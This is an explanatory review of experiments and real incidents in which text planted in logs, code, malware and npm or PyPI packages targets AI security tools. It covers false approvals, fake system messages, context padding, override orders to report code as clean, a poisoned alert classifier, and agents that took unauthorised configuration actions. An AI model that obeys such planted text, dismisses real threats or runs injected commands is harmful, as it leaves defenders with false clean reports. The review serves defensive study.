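Many tests of planted text in logs use agents that can change the systems they monitor. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on network-management tasks. Each agent read a ticket, alert or log excerpt and chose one of six simulated tools, such as those for fetching more logs or changing a device's configuration. Without defences, the agents took an unsafe action in 198 of 240 runs with planted text (82.5%). They did so in only 1.7% of 120 runs on ordinary tasks, so the planted text was very likely the cause.

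Explicit orders to break the rules worked in 67.5% of runs, while more plausible claims, such as a false approval, worked in 97.5%. Pandey and Bhujang also found plausible claims more effective, although their model labelled nothing benign when given a blunt order. Such orders may have worked more often here because the models differed or because these agents had to choose some tool in every run.

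The 82.5% rate measures unsafe actions, so the rate of false reports could be different. An agent might change a firewall without permission and then describe the change accurately. It might also take a safe action, such as opening a ticket, and wrongly write in the ticket that the alert was harmless. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would miss a misleading explanation. Some of their scenarios concerned security alerts that the agent should not dismiss, but even in those, an attack counted as successful only if the agent used a tool unsafely.

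Defenders can also use software to compare a proposed configuration change with a list of approved ones before it takes effect, but no similar list exists of the sentences that a truthful summary should contain.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) found that models that read cloud logs and carry out repairs differed greatly in how often they ran planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none, while Llama 3.3 70B ran 86.2%. When Shah told the models not to carry out fixes, most ran none, but Llama still ran 30%. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes similar laboratory demonstrations from August 2026, in which text in security records led agents to take unauthorised actions. A model that runs no planted commands may still repeat a false assurance. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 ignored the orders but accepted some of the cover stories.

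### A bias added in training

An attacker could also tamper with the model before it reads any logs. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagined a security team that downloads a specially trained model because it scores well on a benchmark. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to classify invented alerts as benign or malicious. In one version of the training data, they marked one user's malicious alerts as benign. Both models then labelled all of that user's malicious test alerts benign.

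After training on correctly labelled data, Llama already called 20% of the same alerts benign, and Qwen called 71% benign. The false labels therefore raised the rate by 80 percentage points for Llama but only 29 for Qwen.

Both biased versions scored 82.7% on the general test, against about 18% for the untrained models, and Karlsen and Eilertsen argue that a team could therefore easily adopt such a model. But 85% of the alerts in the underlying data were benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would have scored about the same. The untrained models may have scored badly because they called almost everything malicious. The experiment shows that training can create a blind spot for one user, but not that the biased models were otherwise good at the job. A team that checked missed attacks separately from overall accuracy would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

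### From the laboratory to a working SOC

An experiment can include a run without planted text for comparison, and Canale's results show how misleading the total can be without one. Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 cases available to his automated attacker before the attacker did anything. After the attacker made up to eight attempts per case, the total was about 34. Planted text caused about 15 of these closures, but reporting only the total would have made it appear responsible for all of them.

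The rates may not hold in a real SOC. Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs from templates, and they note that real logs contain cut-off fields and formatting quirks that could help or hinder an attacker. Their model is also two years old. Canale tested current models, but his simulated company of 200 people faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company would. He also used only one simulated environment, and Gemini 4 did not always give the same answer to the same material.

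Real pipelines could be safer than these test setups. A SOC usually has other tools monitoring the same systems, so an attack missing from one alert may appear in another. Real pipelines could also be less safe, because they may pass text through several models, and the experiments that counted distorted summaries or closed alerts mostly tested one step.

Pandey and Bhujang, the Emerging Evaluations Project, and Canale all scored the model's output without having an analyst read it. An analyst with the raw log open might have caught many of the 115 distorted summaries.

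## Experiments on models that review code

A model that reads a log can rarely test a claim that an outsider has planted there. If an entry describes an attack as an approved security test, nothing else in the entry is likely to disprove it. A model that reviews code has a better chance. If planted text claims that a function checks its input, the model can read the function to see whether it does.

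Planted text might therefore do less harm in code review than in log analysis, but the experimental results are mixed. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found no significant effect on any of eight models. Liu and Gao found that false notes lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points. In a test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, reassuring text cut one model's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%.

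### Reassurance in the prompt

Alexopoulos and colleagues started with 250 pairs of source files from open-source projects, one from before a security fix and one from after. They dropped three damaged files, which left 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones. The median file had 707 lines and the median fix changed five, so the two files in a pair were often nearly identical.

Six models judged every file under five versions of the prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. One version was neutral. One suggested that the code contained a flaw, and another asserted that it did. One suggested that the code was secure, and another asserted that it was free of a particular kind of flaw. The table compares the neutral prompt with the one asserting that the flaw was absent.

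| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, flaw denied | Patched files flagged, neutral prompt | Patched files flagged, flaw denied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
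| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini, the model in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment, stopped flagging almost anything, while Opus 4.5 lost only 6.9 points. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost less than the more recent Sonnet 4.5. With the milder suggestion that the code was secure, GPT-4o-mini lost 23 points and Haiku lost 54, but the other four models lost less than two points each.

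These figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often an attack would succeed. The researchers put the reassurance in the part of the prompt that normally holds the operator's instructions. A model has some reason to trust text there, and an outsider who proposes a code change usually can't edit that part of the prompt.

The high detection rates also overstate how well the models identified the real vulnerabilities. With the neutral prompt, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the patched files too, and Haiku flagged vulnerable and patched files at the same rate. Two of the researchers read the explanations for the flags on vulnerable files and found that between 46% (Opus 4.5) and 71% (Haiku) described a problem unrelated to the real one. Some flags on patched files were justified because those files contained other bugs, but the researchers judged 181 of 240 sampled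 flags (75%) to be false. The models had often overlooked a safeguard in the code or misdescribed what the code did.

A drop in flags can therefore overstate the drop in real flaws found. Opus 4.5 named the real flaw in 54.0% of its detections under the neutral prompt and in 61.5% when the prompt denied the flaw. Multiplying these figures by its detection rates shows that it named the real flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and 55% under the denial. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives 41% and 44%, although its detection rate fell by 22 points. Most of the flags that these two models dropped seem to have been wrong anyway. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, named only 8 of the 247 flaws when the prompt denied them.

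A flag with the wrong explanation still has some value, because the report is not clean and someone may open the file. But a reviewer who receives flags on nine files out of ten will probably not open many of them.

### False notes from a trusted tool

Liu and Gao tested more specific claims. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from the public dataset PrimeVul, again taken from before and after a fix. Their own analyser listed the risky operations in each function, the checks protecting each one, and any missing protection. The researchers falsified some of these notes and asked models whether each function was vulnerable or safe. The study covered 16,572 audits and eleven configurations (models with particular settings, such as extended reasoning) from four vendors.

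One pair consists of the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function in GPAC, an open-source multimedia program. The function uses an identifying number to access memory, and only the fixed version rejects negative numbers. A true note on the vulnerable version is a warning that nothing rules out a negative number. The false assurance replaces that warning with a claim that the function checks for negative numbers. On the fixed version, the false alarm is a claim that this check is missing. A model could refute either false note by reading the function.

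Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations. Both kinds drew the model's attention to the same place, so any difference in the verdicts had to come from the content of the notes.

With true notes, the DeepSeek model deepseek-chat flagged 75% of 83 vulnerable functions. With false assurances it flagged 64%, missing ten functions it had flagged with true notes and flagging one it had missed. Liu and Gao later tested seven models they had not used before, and the detection rate fell by a statistically significant amount in four. It fell 13 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max, 14 for Qwen3.7-Flash, and 19 each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

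False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy on the fixed functions in any of the eleven configurations, and they sometimes raised it. deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions when the notes were true and 79% when they were false alarms.

The models' written answers suggest why. When a note said that a check was missing, the models typically went to the operation, found the check and concluded that the note was wrong. When a note said that a check was present, they more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of those to false assurances. For Kimi K3, the figures were 61% and 24%. Liu and Gao counted disputes with a word-matching rule that misses some of them, so the true rates are probably higher.

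One model, qwen-plus, instead disputed false assurances more often (in 45% of its answers) than false alarms (36%), and the false assurances hardly changed its verdicts on these functions. This fits the explanation, because a model that checks assurances should be harder to mislead with them.

There is another possible explanation. To refute a false alarm, a model only has to find one check, but to refute a false assurance it has to establish that no such check exists, which may be harder. Liu and Gao tested this by giving deepseek-chat the individual claims and asking it to check each one against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually spot a false assurance when asked to look. The gap was wider for whole functions, which often had several notes. Among 57 pairs, the model refuted every false claim about 36 of the vulnerable functions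 and 48 of the fixed ones. Difficulty therefore probably explains part of the asymmetry, although failing to look seems to explain more. (A separate checking step of this kind is also one of the defences that researchers have tested.)

Two features of the design may make the losses larger than those an outsider could cause. The prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, so the models had been told to trust the notes. The false assurances also replaced true warnings, which an outsider who can only add text couldn't do. For deepseek-chat, the true notes had raised detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points over having no notes, although this gain was not statistically significant. Perhaps half of the 11-point loss therefore came from removing the true warnings.

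Other features of the experiments suggest the opposite. The false notes were easy to refute, and the functions in the main test had at most 150 lines. A false claim about how several files work together would take much more effort to verify, and a model that doesn't look for one missing check in a short function seems unlikely to search a whole program for it.

### A measure that takes direction into account

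Accuracy can hide how much a model defers to its notes. If a model already calls nearly every function vulnerable, a note that falsely reports a vulnerability can't change many of its answers, so its accuracy barely falls. The model might seem sceptical of its notes only because it flags most code anyway.

Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards the note's own claim:

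**Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)**, on vulnerable functions

**Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)**, on fixed functions

**Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift**

Suppose a model given true notes calls both versions of the GPAC function vulnerable, which is wrong for the fixed version. Given the false assurance, it calls the vulnerable version safe, which is a shift of +1. Given the false alarm, it looks for the supposedly missing check, finds it, and calls the fixed version safe. That is a shift of −1, because the verdict moved away from the alarm's claim. The asymmetry for this pair is 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest possible value.

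The example also shows a remaining weakness in the measure. If the model had followed both notes, it would have kept calling the fixed version vulnerable, giving an alarm shift of 0 and an asymmetry of 1. A model that follows every note can therefore seem to treat the two kinds differently, just because it already called the fixed version vulnerable.

In the seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive in six of the seven models. A lack of room to move further towards "vulnerable" can't explain all of this, because it could reduce the effect of false alarms to zero but could not reverse it.

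The result is also fairly well protected against selective reporting. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing data from four configurations, where the asymmetry averaged +0.13. They then fixed their prediction and analysis program before running the seven new models. But they published the record of this prediction and program only after the runs, so nobody outside the team can confirm when they were fixed.

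### Comments that made no difference

Thornton reached a more reassuring conclusion. He wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known flaw. Eight models reviewed versions of the programs with no comments and versions with comments that gave false assurances, such as a claim that someone had already reviewed the code.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93.0% to 91.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 91.9%, and DeepSeek Chat improved from 89% to 93%. Three open models found between 53% and 72% without comments; with them, one got slightly worse and the other two improved. Across all eight models, 48 detections turned into misses when the comments were present and 53 misses turned into detections, which is about what chance would produce if the comments had no effect.

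Thornton also tried three kinds of more elaborate comment on 30 of the programs, but they were no more effective than the simpler ones. They seemed at first to improve detection because those 30 programs included none of the Java samples, which were the hardest for the models.

This is good evidence against a large effect on the best commercial models, since Opus 4.6 lost only one detection in 100. The evidence is weaker for the open models. Llama 3.3 70B lost 12 detections and gained 11, and a rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. A test of this size could easily have missed an eight-point drop in its detection rate caused by the comments.

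The scoring may have hidden some failures as well. Software counted a flaw as detected if the model's answer contained any keyword from a prepared list, so an answer that merely repeated words from a comment could count as a success. This error could inflate the scores only for programs with comments, so it would not cancel out in the comparison with uncommented programs, although Thornton argues that any such bias does because he scored both the same way. The error was probably rare, since Thornton found one such case when he checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments.

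In his tests, the open models missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws in code that had no comments, so a team using one of them would get far more falsely clean reports from ordinary mistakes than from planted comments like these. The flaws that commercial models missed most persistently depended on timing or on how several permission rules combined, and comments contributed little to those misses.

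### Reputation, emphasis and earlier verdicts

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of context that a reviewing model might receive along with the code: the author's reputation, the way the prompt described the task, and the result of an earlier check. Each had a reassuring version and an alarming one, and eight models judged the same code under both. The code consisted of 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and 2,212 vulnerable samples in Python and Java.

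The description of the task mattered most. The average gap in detection between its reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2% of the detection rate under a neutral prompt, compared with 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Each gap combines the detections lost to reassurance with any gained from alarm, so these figures are not attack success rates. Here too, the researchers put the cues in the prompt.

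When the prompt stressed the benefits of recognising safe code, the models' average detection rate for the C and C++ flaws was about 25 percentage points lower than under the neutral prompt. An organisation could lower its own detection rate this way without any attacker, because the operator normally writes the task description and a manager tired of false alarms might well add similar wording.

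Different models responded to different cues. The author's reputation affected the five open models about six times as much as the three commercial ones. It had little net effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because 12 verdicts changed in one direction and 15 in the other. The share of flaws that Claude found fell by about 12 points when the prompt said that an earlier analysis had found the code safe. That statement didn't affect GPT-5.2, but the share of vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 flagged fell by 9 points when the prompt said that an earlier analysis had found them vulnerable. A team therefore can't assume that a model that resists one cue will resist the others.

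None of this made the models much better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. When a cue led them to flag more of the vulnerable functions, the share of fixed functions they flagged rose by about the same number of percentage points. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 flagged a vulnerable function only after the prompt attributed it to a security expert, and it named the flaw in just two.

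Liu and Gao argue that their results do not fit this pattern. If their notes had only made the models more or less willing to flag code, false alarms would have changed verdicts about as much as false assurances did. Both findings could be right. An author's reputation gives a model nothing to look up in the code, so it can only change the model's general willingness to flag. A note about a particular check can also lead the model to look for that check, or give it a reason not to look.

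The surrounding text has less influence when the code itself gives a clear answer. Shahriar and colleagues separated flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, from flaws that a reviewer can find only by following the program step by step, such as dividing by a number that may turn out to be zero. The author's reputation shifted detection by about 17 points for the flaws that needed reasoning and 9 points for the recognisable ones. An earlier verdict shifted it by about 17 and 10 points respectively.

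### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains some of the disagreement. The same reassurance lowered Opus 4.5's score by 7 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 94. But the model can't be the whole explanation, because Thornton found no effect even on a small open model that missed almost half of the flaws. Thornton also tested DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, as did Liu and Gao. It did slightly better with Thornton's comments, but its score fell 11 points with Liu and Gao's notes. DeepSeek may have changed the model behind that name between the two studies, but more likely the tests differed in ways that affected the results.

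The studies also differ in where the reassurance appeared to come from. In the framing study by Alexopoulos and colleagues it appeared to come from the operator, and in Liu and Gao's from an analysis tool that the prompt described as exact. In Thornton's it came from comments in the code, which anyone who contributes to a project can write. Thornton suggests that models learn some scepticism about comments from training on real programs, where comments and code often disagree. The losses were largest for the operator's claims and smallest for the comments, as expected if models give more weight to more trusted sources. But none of these studies varied only the source while keeping the claim and the code the same, so this explanation is untested.

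A pipeline that copies a contributor's claim into a tool's report, or into the model's instructions, might give that claim more influence than it had as a comment. Liu and Gao recommend checking a tool's guarantees above all other input, including its alarms.

The code also differed. Thornton's programs were short, and conventional analysis tools could find the flaw in every one. Shahriar and colleagues report that surrounding text has the least effect on whether models detect recognisable flaws, so Thornton may have tested code on which models are hard to mislead. Real projects contain longer files and less obvious flaws. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* tested a different case, malicious scripts, in which the attacker chooses the program as well as the planted text.

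Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement too. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits, but most of their individual comparisons rested on fewer than 100 functions. When they repeated the test with deepseek-chat on two other sets of functions, detection fell by 9 points on one and 6 on the other, and neither result was statistically significant. With either set alone, they might have reported no effect. Across all three sets, which included 290 vulnerable functions, detection fell from 61% to 53%. qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected on the first set, lost 11 points on another. A loss of about 8 points is therefore the best estimate for both models under these conditions, though Liu and Gao decided to pool the results only after seeing them. A test on 100 programs could miss an effect of that size, even though it would matter in a busy review pipeline.

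The studies also differed in how persistent they assumed attackers to be. Thornton wrote his comments once and did not adapt them to any model. Alexopoulos and colleagues got a similar result with stock wording, which failed or backfired against two widely used review tools, but a persistent attacker usually succeeded. In Canale's log experiment, however, repeated attempts gained nothing further against the larger model. Still, if a security team tries a fixed list of planted comments on its reviewing model and none of them work, it has learned only how the model handles an attacker who gives up after one try. One possible defence is to remove the contributor's descriptions before the model sees the change.

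## Attempts found in real malware and software packages

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the text. Since June 2025, security companies have also reported finding planted text in malware and software packages in circulation. These cases show what real authors hoped to achieve, but reveal much less about how often such text works.

### Requests for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs. The program, named Skynet by its author, looked for signs that it was running on an analyst's test machine, tried to read stored login keys and set up an anonymous network connection. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), it also contained text ordering any language model examining it to abandon its task and answer that it had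 found no malware.

Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the order and continued the analysis. The demonstration did not measure how often such orders fail, but the result is consistent with Pandey and Bhujang's log-classification test, in which blunt orders also failed.

Skynet may never have been meant for use. It prepared resources it didn't need and printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research thought it was a component or a trial, and could only guess why its author had included the instruction.

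In December 2025, Koi Security described a harmful package on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install code. It posed as an add-on for ESLint, a popular tool for finding mistakes in programs, but contained no working add-on. When someone installed it, it copied the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to its author. One version also contained text that gave an order to the AI model and falsely stated that the code was legitimate. The program never used this text, so it could only have been meant for a person or model reading the code.

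Koi Security does not know whether the text fooled any tool, but the package's history might suggest that it did. A project of the Open Source Security Foundation had flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but no vulnerability database flagged the version with the planted text. The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads and found the package still available.

Koi Security itself gives a more ordinary explanation. The databases listed only one version and did not extend the warning to later ones, although their malicious behaviour was identical. The registry had not removed even the listed version. The package could therefore have survived without its text deceiving anyone.

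It's also unclear which of the two cases came first. Check Point Research presented Skynet as the first attempt of its kind, but Koi Security doesn't date the version of the package that contained the planted text. The package's author first uploaded it in February 2024 and kept publishing updates, so the planted text may be older than Skynet.

### Cloudflare's find and the test it prompted

According to Cloudflare (2026), the next known target was its own AI scanner. The company lets customers run small programs called Workers on its network and checks them for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers were following a rise in scripts that used Workers to relay hidden internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI systems, repeated in several languages, claiming that the code was safe. Cloudflare flagged the script during routine analysis.

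The researchers then tested whether such notices work, starting with short extracts of malicious code and 2,700 queries. The notices backfired with most of the cheaper models because the models treated so much reassurance as suspicious.

But a working scanner usually receives the whole script, so the researchers ran a larger test. They added varying numbers of false safety notices to 100 complete scripts that they had already confirmed to be malicious or abusive, then sent the scripts to seven models in a total of 18,400 queries. Cloudflare does not name the models but divides them into cheaper and flagship ones.

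The models detected an average of 67.3% of the scripts without notices. They detected 53.3% when notices made up a very small share of the file and 99% when notices made up a large share.

These averages cover models that behaved very differently. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with a modest number of notices. Another flagged 91% of the scripts with the largest number. A third lost some detections at every number of notices. One flagship model's detection rate hardly changed with small numbers of notices but rose from 67% to 76% with the largest.

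The language of the notices also affected some models, and in one case changing it raised detection by 14 percentage points. A model that detects more because of the language is not checking whether the notice is true, so some correct verdicts may have had little to do with the code.

### Safety notices or large files

File size may explain as much of the fall from 67.3% to 53.3% as the notices do. Cloudflare found that the models detected almost all malicious scripts under 500 KB but only 12–18% of those over 3 MB, regardless of the notices' wording. The large files consisted mostly of harmless published libraries with a little malicious code among them. Some were too long for a model to take in at once. Others fit, but the model still missed the malicious lines.

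File size affects how much of a file the notices take up. Notices that fill half of a short script are a tiny part of a 3 MB file, so files in which notices have a small share will tend to be larger. The models often miss malicious code in large files anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that the notices have no effect at all. Suppose also that every script is either small, in which case the models always detect it, or large, in which case they detect it 15% of the time. Then:

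**Average detection = 100% − 85% × (share of files that are large)**

Differences in file size alone could produce all three of Cloudflare's averages, even if the notices had no effect on any model's verdict. An overall average of 67.3% would mean that about 38% of all the scripts were large. Where notices made up a small share of the file, detection would be 53.3% if 55% of the scripts were large. Where notices made up a large share, it would be 99% if only about 1% were large. The 1% figure is quite plausible, because it takes an enormous number of notices to fill much of a 3 MB file.

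The real scripts also included files of intermediate size, so this calculation shows only that the averages can't settle the question. The results for individual models are better evidence. If each model judged the same 100 scripts with and without notices, as the design suggests, the mix of sizes was the same in both conditions and can't explain why one model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%.

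The notices probably misled at least one cheaper model, but the 14-point fall in the average is a poor estimate of their effect. A better estimate would compare results for the same script with and without the notice, and report small and large files separately. The detection rates are also hard to judge because the test included no harmless scripts, so a model that flags nearly everything would score well.

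The result for large files may be the most useful one for an attacker, because it requires no false assurance that the code is safe. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) mentions an npm package whose author seems to have had a similar idea. The author filled a file with one phrase repeated over and over, apparently hoping that the model would reach its input limit before it could analyse the malicious script.

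### Text meant to stop the analysis

The planted text in Skynet, the npm package and the Workers script was meant to get a favourable verdict from the AI. In several cases from mid-2026, the author seems to have wanted to stop the AI from giving any verdict.

SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac program uploaded to VirusTotal in May 2026. The malware gives its operator remote control of the computer and can steal browser data and stored passwords. SentinelOne links it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea, partly because Apple's malware rules place it in a family that SentinelOne already associates with that country.

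The program contains 38 fake system messages that report problems such as an expired login, a full disk and repeated failures. SentinelOne thinks the author wanted an AI agent to conclude that its session had broken down, and to abandon or shorten the analysis. Unlike a false assurance that the program is safe, these messages make false claims about the conditions in which the agent is working.

On 23 June, a month after the upload, the antivirus engines on VirusTotal that examine files without running them still did not detect the program. The invented messages probably had little to do with this, because these engines mostly look for known patterns in code. SentinelOne did not test the messages on a model.

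The clearest known request for a falsely clean report appeared in June 2026. StepSecurity (2026) lists 29 compromised packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, in what it calls the Hades campaign. Many were tools for biological research. SC Media reports that some were legitimate packages the attackers had infected and others were new, some with names imitating well-known packages. The malware was a worm that stole passwords and access keys, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages.

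The planted text instructed any model reading the file to ignore the malicious code, classify the package as clean and write a report saying it was clean. StepSecurity warns that this could work on scanners that do not separate the file's contents from their own instructions, but it reports no case in which a scanner was fooled.

The Hades worm could also make an infected package look trustworthy without planting text for a model to read. StepSecurity found that when the worm ran on an organisation's official build system, it used that system's identity to write and sign its own record of the package's origin. It then added its malicious code to the package and published the package with that record, so it appeared to be a verified official build. A reviewer or model that takes a valid signature as evidence of safety would be misled.

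Accounts of the campaign differ on what the planted text was for. Socket, another security company, thought it could make a model refuse, become confused or reach a verdict too early, according to a passage quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026). ESET says that Socket found both invented system instructions and material likely to trigger a model's safety rules. The text may therefore have combined an instruction to report the package as clean with material meant to stop the analysis. Socket also said that conventional methods, such as searching for known code patterns or watching what a program does, still worked.

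Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a real npm package from the same family of worms, Shai-Hulud. Its planted text resembled material that AI products are designed to refuse to discuss. It did not claim that the package was safe or ask for a clean verdict.

Cohen, of the security company JFrog, gave the file to several AI products in the ways people normally use them, and none called it clean. Anthropic's Claude refused in every setup he tried, including the coding agent Claude Code. Google's Gemini refused when he used its programming interface, but identified the malware when he used the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on his own hardware all read the file to the end and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

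The refusals came from a guardrail, not from a failure to understand the code. Many AI products have a guardrail, a separate safety filter that checks the model's input and output. Cohen watched some of the blocked answers as they appeared. The model had begun to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the filter replaced the answer with a refusal. A more capable model might not help if the same filter stayed in front of it.

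A refusal becomes a falsely clean report only if the surrounding software treats it as "nothing found". Cohen tested AI products rather than complete scanning pipelines, so his results don't show how often that happens. He also used only one file, and warns that the results will change as companies adjust their filters. His is still the most informative test of planted text from real malware, because it shows that an attempt can partly succeed against current products without misleading the model about the code.

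It is hard to tell how many packages in this family carried such text. Zscaler compared three waves of the attacks and listed text targeting AI scanners only for Hades, but Cohen found some in an npm package, probably because the companies examined different samples. SentinelOne reports that leaked code from the worm contained a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

In September 2026, ESET reported a case from a targeted attack in Ukraine. UAC-0099, a group that ESET describes as aligned with Russia, used a short script early in the attack to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. The script also contained a decoy request for the kind of help that language models refuse to give. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and believes the group wanted an AI scanner to stop before it reached the malicious code.

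ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected the target to have an AI system among its defences. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. GuardBreaker is better evidence of serious intent than Skynet because a known group used it in a real operation. But it isn't strong evidence that the group believed the trick would work, because a line of text that does nothing when the script runs takes almost no effort to add. An attacker might include one on the slightest chance that it would help.

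Attackers appear to have moved from seeking a clean verdict to seeking no verdict, though a handful of cases is too few to establish a trend, and the Hades text seems to combine both approaches. The move would make some sense, because getting a clean verdict means persuading a model that may also be able to read the malicious code, while getting a refusal may only require setting off a filter that reacts to a forbidden subject regardless of why it is there.

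### How common planted text is on the web

Individual cases do not show how common such text is. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched for it on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Two of the researchers then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject.

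They confirmed 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Examples from two services that search for devices and servers on the internet brought the total to 15,387.

The researchers sorted these injections by purpose. One injection could have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of total |
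|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 | 27% |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Improve the standing of a person, product or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

Most attempts to get a favourable verdict are in the fifth row, which includes 502 demands for a positive review (about 3% of all injections) and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. The rest of the row is mostly product promotion and demands that the model cite a particular page. None of the categories covers security verdicts, so the study gives no rate for attempts to obtain a falsely clean report. The 3% is at best a rough guide to the share of web injections that seek approval of any kind.

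In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator wrote 80.6% of the injections, often to deter programs that copy web content. Visitors added only 1.8%, for example in comments on blogs and forums. An intruder who writes in someone else's log is more like these visitors than like a site operator.

Khodayari and colleagues' search method probably missed much of the text most relevant to security reports. They found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task directly. But they had searched for phrases associated with such orders, so they were unlikely to find a false assurance worded as an ordinary statement of fact. In the text they did find, 54 templates accounted for 95% of it, so much of the prevalence figure comes from people copying the same few orders.

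These orders rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. When the models received a page as plain text, they obeyed in at most 8% of trials, and smaller models obeyed most often. When the page kept its structure, such as the markings that separate a heading from a hidden note, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Since nearly all of the injections were direct orders, the results are limited evidence of how a model would treat a plausible claim that suspicious traffic was an approved test.

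### Why successes rarely come to light

Planted text has caused serious damage outside the laboratory when it was meant to make an AI system act. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (grith.ai blog, 2026) describes one case. An AI bot that sorted bug reports for Cline, a coding tool, followed an instruction in one of them, and the attacker obtained the credential needed to publish new versions of Cline. For the next eight hours, everyone who installed or updated the tool also received a second AI agent with full access to their machine. The compromised version was downloaded about 4,000 times before it was withdrawn.

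That attack left unwanted software on thousands of computers, where people could find it. When a falsely clean report says that nothing happened, the organisation sees no reason to open a case. Successful attempts are therefore less likely to become known than failed ones.

An example with invented figures shows how misleading this could be. Suppose half of all attempts produce a falsely clean report, and researchers eventually learn of 40% of the failures but only 2% of the successes. Only one in 21 known cases would then be a success. The security companies' reports describe seven cases of planted text in malware or packages, counting all the Shai-Hulud samples as one. With the invented rates, a collection of seven cases would have about a 71% chance of containing no successes, even though half of all attempts had worked.

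The real cases are even less informative, because most of the seven have no known outcome. Someone found the planted text and perhaps tried it on a few models afterwards, but it is not known whether the text had already misled a scanner elsewhere.

All seven cases also involve programs or scripts rather than logs. Attackers may prefer programs and scripts, but the pattern may also reflect what researchers can see. Anyone can download a public package, so a company that was never deceived can find planted text that deceived another company's scanner. Logs are private. If the bicycle company's intruder planted text in its web log, only the IT manager could find it, and he has already signed a clean report.

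Known cases may rise faster than attempts. Koi Security found the package it reported because it had trained its software to look for text aimed at AI scanners, and other companies now have examples to search for. These companies also sell security products, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as urgent. That is a reason for caution about their predictions, and about claims that a technique could fool scanners when nobody has reported a test. It gives little reason to doubt that the text exists, because several of the companies published details that let others identify the same files.

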